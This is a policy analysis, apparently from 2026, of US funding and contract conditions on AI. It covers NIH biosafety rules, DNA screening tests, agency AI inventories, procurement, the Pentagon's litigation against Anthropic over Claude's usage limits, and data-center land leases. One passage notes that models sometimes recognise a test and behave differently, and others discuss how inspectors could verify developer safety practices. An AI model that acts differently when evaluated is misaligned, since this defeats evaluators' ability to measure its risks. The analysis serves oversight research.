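The National Institutes of Health (NIH) attaches a much broader condition to its research money. Since 1976 it has published safety guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must apply the guidelines to all the recombinant DNA research it conducts or sponsors, including projects that a company or charity pays for. This is a true conduct requirement, and the equivalent for AI would be a grant that obliged a developer to test every model it trains.

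The institution does most of the checking. It sets up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside, to review experiments and the laboratories where they are done. It must also report serious accidents and violations to NIH, which can suspend or end its funding. A committee on site knows far more about the work than an official in Washington, but most of its members may be colleagues of the scientists whose experiments they review.

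A private company that gets no NIH money for this research can ignore the guidelines unless another funder or a law requires it to follow them. NIH invites such companies to comply voluntarily, and many have. Cambridge, Massachusetts, didn't want to rely on voluntary compliance, so in 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city. Frontier AI developers that earn little from the government are in much the same position as these companies, so reaching them may take a law as well as a funding condition.

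In 2024 the Biden White House tried to use research money to influence companies that it didn't fund. Some firms make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Its framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The framework was due to take effect in the spring of 2025. Suppliers would show that they qualified by publicly stating that they followed it, which is again self-attestation.

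Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT had already tested how well suppliers screened orders. With the FBI's approval, the group ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Test purchases like this are cheap and don't need the supplier's cooperation. They show whether a safeguard works against a particular trick, but not how often criminals try it.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, and the purchasing rule stalled. The same order called for new terms in life-science research contracts and grants. Recipients would have to accept that compliance was material under the False Claims Act, and an institution that violated the terms could lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties do little to enforce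 the screening rule because its new text has not been issued.

### How agencies carry out AI requirements

Federal agencies have had trouble with the much simpler task of listing the AI they use. In December 2023, GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* reported that 20 of 23 agencies had together listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of those inventories had missing or inaccurate data. In a separate review two months later, GAO found that one of the two AI cybersecurity uses listed by the Department of Homeland Security wasn't AI.

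Inventories help auditors only if agencies recognize AI when they buy it. The lists also go out of date quickly. GAO's July 2025 review of generative AI found that the number of uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, so an inspector working from the 2023 list would have missed most of the 2024 uses.

Agencies also got extra time to comply. The White House's combined inventory for 2024 included 206 uses affecting people's rights or safety for which agencies had received extensions of up to a year. An extension can be sensible when a hospital already depends on a system and can't replace it quickly, but it lets the agency keep using the system without the required safeguards in the meantime.

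Researchers outside government have an even harder time checking compliance. For *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. They could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the share of requirements actually met could be higher.

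Inspectors general can demand internal records and visit contractors, but they have done so only occasionally for AI. One of the five Pentagon audits, from June 2020, was about protecting AI data and technology. It covered two contractors and led to 14 recommendations on cybersecurity weaknesses. The auditors looked for ordinary security failures, so a contractor could have passed without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

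### What contracts and purchasing staff reveal

An agency can't enforce a condition it left out of the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classified 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. About 5% dealt with transparency, 3% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can persist for years. These percentages don't measure how strong the provisions are, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean weak protection.

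Interviews help explain why the terms are missing. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, spoke with 19 employees in seven cities. The cities normally review tools when they invite bids, but some AI tools bypassed that review because they cost too little to require competitive bidding, came as free trials or arrived as new features in software the city already used. Staff also struggled to evaluate vendors' claims and to get information or concessions from vendors. Federal deals that offer a chatbot for a dollar or less create a similar risk if officials treat a low price as a reason for a light review.

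*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) is a first-hand account from San Antonio, where Royall's team ran nearly 30 pilot projects over seven years. Some image or data classifiers that vendors had trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed in the city. When the team added responsible AI requirements to larger purchases, it found that San Antonio alone lacked the market power to make them succeed. Royall also notes that a city can rely on independent laboratories to test water treatment chemicals but has no comparable system for AI.

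She suggests that cities buy together and set shared performance standards. This would give them more leverage, but a mistake would also affect more cities. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many governments can adopt a contract that one state negotiated, so any weak terms in it apply to all of them.

Federal officials described similar shortages in GAO's July 2025 review. They said they had difficulty complying with existing federal policies on generative AI and finding enough technical staff and money.

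Interviews can uncover free trials and failed negotiations that never appear in a contract database. But the 19 city employees interviewed can't represent thousands of local governments, and people who volunteer for a study of AI purchasing probably care about it more than their colleagues do. City employees also see only what vendors show them, so these interviews can't establish whether a developer tested its model as carefully as it claimed.

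### Comparing the ways to verify a condition

| Method | Cost | Access | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Lowest | The company can see all its own systems and records | The company overlooks problems or lies about them |
| Outside audit | Up to $117,768 per assessment in the Pentagon's estimate | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The auditor is unqualified, or lenient toward a paying client |
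| Government inspection | Public salaries and scarce specialists | Whatever the contract or law allows | Inspectors reach few companies and may see a staged performance |

Companies can make honest mistakes in self-assessments, and MORSECORP didn't correct its score even after learning it was wrong. An outside auditor reduces this risk but costs money. Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their fees, but their independence doesn't prevent staging. In the 1960s, some hospitals moved patients around before a visit to appear compliant. Surprise visits and tips from employees make this harder.

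The cost that helped stop CMMC would matter much less for frontier AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $128,000 a minute, so it earned the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800 in less than five minutes. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with 80,000 contractors that need Level 2 certification. The harder problems are finding inspectors who understand the technology and persuading developers to let them see valuable secrets. CSET recommended mandatory training for federal purchasing staff and a government center of AI specialists to oversee assessments.

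Protecting model weights is the practice that most resembles defense cybersecurity. An inspector can list the accounts with access to the weights, try to copy a harmless test file out of the system and check whether anyone notices. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the weights. But a visit only shows how the systems are protected that day, and the developer may change them the following week. Continuous records help if the developer can't edit them.

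Safeguards on a public product are the easiest to observe, because an inspector can open an account and try to get forbidden help, much as the MIT group ordered disguised DNA. GSA's clause already lets agencies run safety tests on the models they buy. A failed test proves that a weakness exists, but a model may pass only because the tester didn't find the right prompt.

Testing before release leaves dated records, and an inspector can rerun some of the tests to see whether the scores match. Judging whether the developer tried its best to bring out a dangerous ability is harder. Models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, which can mislead both the developer and the inspector. An inspector would also need to know about models that the developer uses internally and never sells. The developer's own list of models may be incomplete, as the federal inventories were, so the inspector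 should compare it with records of large training runs.

Incident reports are difficult to interpret on their own. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 defense contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon. A contractor that reported none might have had good security or might have failed to notice an intruder. An inspector could compare an AI company's reports with its internal alerts and interview the staff who handled them, but would find little evidence of an attack that nobody had detected.

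Conditions that depend on judgment are the hardest to inspect. Suppose a contract requires a developer to delay any model that poses an "unacceptable" risk. An inspector can read the test results and the minutes of the meeting where executives approved the release, and can ask whether anyone objected. But unless the contract also sets a threshold for unacceptable risk, the inspector has no agreed standard for judging whether the release violated it.

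## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to drop the company's own safety limits on its AI model, Claude. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to remove those limits, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every military contractor. Two federal courts have issued conflicting rulings on the government's response.

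### How the negotiations broke down

Both limits were already in the military's usage policy when Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, in July 2025. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic it would have to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

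Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

From December to early March, Under Secretary Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed each other arguments and draft contract terms. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would prevent less surveillance than it seemed to. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

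Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national-security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

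Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

### The order to every agency

President Trump answered on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order for the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." As written, his ban covered even a defense company that used Claude only to write advertisements for its civilian products.

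Agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on its systems, and GSA suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize it. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from an internal website.

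Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to apply the ban to contractors. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, one from 2010 and one from 2018, which is why there are two cases. A challenge under the 2018 law has to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On March 9, Anthropic filed there and also sued in San Francisco over the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law.

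### What worried the Pentagon

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed one of its lines. He described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company.

He also gave two examples of interference. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they ever needed an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

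One can take this concern seriously without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work, and calling a company's headquarters is a poor way to settle a question during combat. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical military AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

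NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the argument was mostly about who decides. Anthropic could argue that a customer with no such plans has no reason to refuse a promise, to which the Pentagon could reply that plans change in wartime and that it should not need a supplier's permission to change them.

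### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance." Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. Officials had accepted the same two limits for about two years and recorded no supply chain concern until the disagreement became public.

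Lin declined to apply the balancing test for contractors' speech, because a ban on doing business with other private companies goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. It can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of tampered updates. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could tamper with an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and aired its objections.

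The government had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters to the committees didn't include that explanation. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

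Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. A few agencies won on narrower points because they had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On April 8 the judges in Washington declined to suspend Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

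On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas focused less on whether Anthropic could access a deployed model than on how it had trained the model. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The company also trains Claude on a constitution, a written set of principles and values. Katsas reasoned that these facts, together with the dispute over the military operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

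This reasoning mixes two kinds of restriction. The disputed limits existed only in the contract, while the refusals came from the model and its safeguards, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version. But the majority's broader point doesn't depend on that example. A model trained to act on values might refuse an order in a situation the contract doesn't cover. At oral argument, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

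The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not to the company's support for AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the written determination on March 19, ten days after it had gone to court.

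Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she concluded that the term "supply chain risk" reflected Congress's worry about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

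### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts applied different statutes, and this explains part of the difference.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 law on military purchasing | 2018 law on purchasing by federal agencies |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
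| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Adequate |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the 2010-law designation | The 2018-law designation |

An American company that openly negotiates its terms is plainly a "person," though it is hard to describe as an adversary. The D.C. Circuit then had to decide what "manipulate" means. The majority used a dictionary definition, roughly to arrange or control something skillfully. That definition requires no bad motive, so the majority looked at what Anthropic did rather than why.

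I find neither reading of the 2018 law absurd. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had similar acts in mind. Frazier (2026) makes a related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, based on Congress's account of the threats. The majority can answer that Congress already had a law about adversaries when it wrote "any person" in 2018.

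Both courts were looking at the same weeks of negotiation, so the statutes can't explain their disagreement over free speech. Lin considered the insults, the timing and the ban on private business together and inferred a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from military systems, which a refused contract term explains more naturally than a wish to punish does. It also deferred more to the Pentagon's judgments about national security. The majority wrote that the President and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

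On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

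### What Anthropic lost and kept

Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide order and from the ban on its private dealings with military contractors.

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, defense contractors immediately began checking how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's actions. The company predicted that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients if the measures remained in place.

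Accounts conflict on the status of Anthropic's direct contracts with the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them after the March notice, but in the San Francisco case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Neither account specifies how much of the $200 million Anthropic received.

Anthropic kept much of its civilian business, including its work for the health department and its discount agreement with GSA. Even some security agencies wanted Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was in force, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos.

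Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, even though the designation under the 2018 law was in effect from March. Losing the Pentagon as a customer therefore did little visible damage. The ban on dealing with military contractors was the larger threat, but the injunction suspended it too early for these figures to show how much harm it could have done.

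The remaining exclusion may still affect contractors' work outside defense. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that still used Claude for private clients would have to keep it out of its military work and be able to prove that it had done so.

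### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January policy covered every AI contract, so it applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI too. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. He made that claim while negotiating, and a company can have many reasons to stay silent about a use it dislikes.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal included a "safety layer." In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. But he raised a real question about whether OpenAI's safeguard could stop a lawful order that the Pentagon insisted on. That would matter more than whether the contract mentioned a safeguard,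 because a technical safeguard that the developer runs can block a use as it happens, while a promise depends on the customer keeping it.

Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. In the San Francisco case, 38 people at AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

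### What the case shows about leverage

Before the February deadline, the Pentagon had used ordinary bargaining to get Anthropic to agree to drop most of its restrictions on military use, a larger concession than one would guess from the public argument. We don't know how much the company valued those restrictions. The threats of late February put far more pressure on Anthropic, but it kept the last two.

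This fits a company that will give up some safeguards for business but not others. Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that AI developers in general can't be moved by money. The case is famous because Anthropic refused. A company that gives way leaves no lawsuit and often no public record, so outsiders might not know if other developers had deleted similar limits.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so it could manage without Anthropic if the company refused. An agency that wants stricter safety practices has that advantage only if at least one good supplier will accept them.

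Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, an administration with different priorities could exclude a company for refusing a security inspection or a test for dangerous abilities, if it considered that term essential. The 2018 law also covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, so an agency might use it against a developer whose models are easy for outsiders to tamper with. The agency would still have to show that milder measures weren't reasonably available. But the court's reasoning also lets an agency treat a model's built-in refusals as the danger, which puts a developer's safety training at risk whenever officials find it inconvenient.

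### Contracts as limits on military AI

Anthropic's terms would have been difficult to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it would have had to take the Pentagon's word that it was complying. This would have been self-attestation by the buyer rather than the developer. If Anthropic had learned of a violation, it could have complained, sued or withheld the next model, but it could not have switched off the one already installed.

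The wording would also have caused trouble, because "mass surveillance" is about as hard to define in a contract as the "unbiased AI" requirement that Jessica Tillipman called unworkable. The term clearly covers a search of everyone's phone records and clearly excludes a search of one suspect's, but an analyst who asks Claude to find patterns in the purchased location data of 5,000 people falls somewhere in between. The contract would need either a definition or a person with the authority to decide such cases. Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic shows how badly leaving the decision to a person can go.

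A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. Anthropic's limits would not have restricted the same analyst using a competitor's model. Congress could restrict every military user and supplier at once, and inspectors general could investigate violations without relying on what a company can see. Legislation would also address Trump and Hegseth's objection that unelected executives should not decide how the country fights. But Congress is slow, and Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind. Until the law catches up, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on a lawful but dangerous use.

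His two limits probably need different solutions. Testing can measure how unreliable Claude is at choosing targets, and a better model might fix the problem. The Pentagon could agree not to use a model for a task until the model passes a specified test, which is a normal condition for military equipment. Better technology would not settle the argument over surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance easier.

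## Conditions on grants, public land and state contracts

Federal rules for buying AI don't require developers to test or protect models that the government isn't buying. In January 2025, President Biden tried to get developers to test and protect such models by offering them federal land for data centers in return. President Trump withdrew the offer six months later and then tried to use broadband grants to discourage states from regulating AI.

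### Federal land for AI data centers

Six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each to lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers," meaning ones that could produce a model about as good as the best in existence. Bidders had to describe the AI training they planned to do on the site and how they would keep it secure. The departments would then weigh each bidder's safety and security measures along with its financing, energy use, labor standards and other factors.

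The winners' leases were supposed to contain several duties related to AI risk:

- The company had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered any model weights it developed, used or stored at the site. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards.
- A company that owned or operated a data center had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The two would do joint research and evaluate models for risks to national security and "other significant risks."
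- The company had to work with the government on regular assessments of what its models meant for national security. It also had to offer the government access to them at market rates or better.
- It had to report who was investing in the project, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national-security grounds.

Other terms called for new clean power, a share of American-made chips and plans to offer spare computing capacity to small firms.

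The security and evaluation duties were conduct requirements, because they applied whether or not an agency ever used the model. The evaluation duty covered models that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. It would therefore have covered a model trained on private land in Texas if the developer later ran it at a federal site to serve customers. It would not have covered a model that the developer kept off the site altogether.

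Even so, the order set no minimum score for models and did not let the government delay a release. A developer could have cooperated fully with an evaluation, learned that its model gave useful help with biological weapons, and released it anyway. The departments also had to include only the terms that they had the legal power to impose and considered consistent with the public interest, so a reluctant secretary could have left some out.

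The departments would also have had limited leverage. Tenants had to pay fair market value for the land, as well as the cost of environmental reviews, power supplies and transmission lines. They would mainly have saved time, because the sites offered a good grid connection and an easier path to permits. A developer that could get power just as quickly on private land had little reason to accept the conditions.

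Probably no lease ever carried these duties. The order called for a competition by the end of March 2025 and winners by June 30, but in April the Energy Department was still asking companies for information about possible sites. Trump revoked the order on July 23 through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, according to the U.S. Code notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. The department announced its four chosen locations the next day. The new order told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data center projects, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives, but did not keep the duty to cooperate on model evaluations.

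A signed lease might have survived the change of president, because revoking an executive order doesn't by itself change existing contracts. But Biden left his successor to run the whole competition, so no contracts had been signed.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which uses funding conditions for nearly the opposite purpose. It presses states not to adopt AI rules that the administration considers burdensome. The order argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and slow the United States in its race with rivals.

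The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. In the same period, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had to issue a notice making the listed states ineligible for part of the money in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD). Other agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state either not to pass a conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

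Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it, and gave it $42 billion. The Trump administration then told states to favor the cheapest technology instead of fiber-optic cable. About $21 billion remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order threatens this "non-deployment" money, which states hoped to spend on things other than building networks, such as digital skills, devices or better 911 systems.

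The $21 billion averages $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program, though actual shares vary. California was originally due about $1.86 billion and has received $1.42 billion for construction, which suggests it has roughly $440 million left to lose. That is about 0.14% of the state's annual budget of some $320 billion, far too little to resemble the Medicaid threat that the Supreme Court found coercive. Discretionary grants could put much more money at risk, but the order only asked agencies to study them.

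#### Which laws could cost a state its money

The order singles out for the Commerce list laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The second type could include frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An administration that regards a required safety report as compelled speech could put all three states' laws on the list.

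The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The order's written exemptions cover child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI, but they appear in a section about legislation that officials were to draft for Congress. The sections on the Commerce list and the grants contain no such exemptions, although Secure Privacy, a company that sells privacy software, describes them as limits on the whole order. A state therefore can't be sure that its purchasing rules are exempt.

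The condition also has a legal weakness, because Congress attached no AI terms to the broadband money. Representative Doris Matsui of California made this point to NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, at a House hearing in June 2026. The order seems written to meet this objection, since it limits the ban to what federal law allows and directs NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws undermines broadband projects. Roth told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship." Many AI services do need fast connections, and companies may invest less where rules differ. But whether Illinois makes AI developers hire auditors doesn't change how much a farmhouse there needs internet access.

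### What happened to the threat in 2026

NTIA's notice was due on March 11, 2026. The agency instead delayed its guidance on the remaining money for every state, including those with no significant AI laws. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Roth said at the June hearing there was "no final decision" on the AI condition. She promised guidance on the money "this summer." Matsui also co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order.

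On September 3, NTIA announced that it would spend some of the $21 billion on a new round of construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses for later and said the next day that more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month, six senators from both parties pressed the agency to release it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). By November 12, states had lists of locations that might qualify for the new round and about three months to settle challenges to them (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*).

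The new round weakens the AI condition. The order makes states ineligible only for non-deployment funds, so NTIA can no longer use the condition to withhold money that it moves into construction. The delay also annoys the administration's Republican allies in the Senate, who wanted the money for their own states. Deb Fischer of Nebraska hoped to spend some of it on farming technology.

#### How states reacted

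States passed AI laws anyway. Six months after the order, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state over AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the AP that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that some sponsors were Republicans. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a trade group's December finding that interest in AI legislation was bipartisan.

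The Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI bill almost unanimously while the threat was pending. The bill's sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill went further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies.

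These reactions don't prove that the threat had no effect. Legislators who quietly dropped a bill would leave little evidence, and the AP noted that many of the new bills were narrower than earlier attempts. However, governors had already vetoed or derailed several broad bills because they considered them too hard on the industry, so legislators had a reason to write narrower bills even without federal pressure.

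Colorado is the most visible example of a state retreating from its AI law. Trump's order criticized the state's law against "algorithmic discrimination," which covered AI decisions that disadvantage protected groups. By July the state had repealed it, though a new federal proposal against state AI laws still mentioned it, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Broadband money was at most one of several reasons for the repeal, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, months before Trump signed the order, and the law also faced a lawsuit.

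#### Lawsuits as an alternative to money

The order gave the administration a second way to pressure states. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. Secure Privacy reports that xAI sued Colorado over its law on April 9 and that the department joined the case on April 24. In June, however, the AP found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. The AP may have meant only lawsuits that the government starts itself, which would exclude xAI's case.

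In November the Justice Department merged the unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force that will also lead AI prosecutions (Stanciuc 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Lawsuits could do more than the funding condition to stop a state law, because a court can block the law against the state's wishes, while a state that doesn't want the broadband money can keep its law.

A judge may find a state's challenge to the funding condition premature until NTIA issues a notice or denies money. Meanwhile, the legislature has to decide whether to pass a bill without knowing if it will cost the state any funding.

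### California's broadband grant

A different broadband condition, which concerns internet service rather than AI, shows what a state may do when real money is at stake and the deadline is close. In late 2025 NTIA added "Condition 50" to the terms of BEAD construction grants. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) explains that a state accepting the money must agree not to enforce its own broadband rules for 14 years against any internet provider that receives some of it. The ban on enforcement covers a provider's whole business in the state, including customers whose connections the grant didn't pay for, and applies to laws the state hasn't passed yet.

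California had until November 1, 2026, to accept $1.42 billion for internet connections to 270,000 homes and businesses. Most of the money would go to large companies such as Comcast, AT&T and SpaceX. Consumer advocates urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse it because they feared the state would lose its net neutrality law, which stops providers from slowing or blocking particular websites, and its rules requiring cheap plans for poor households.

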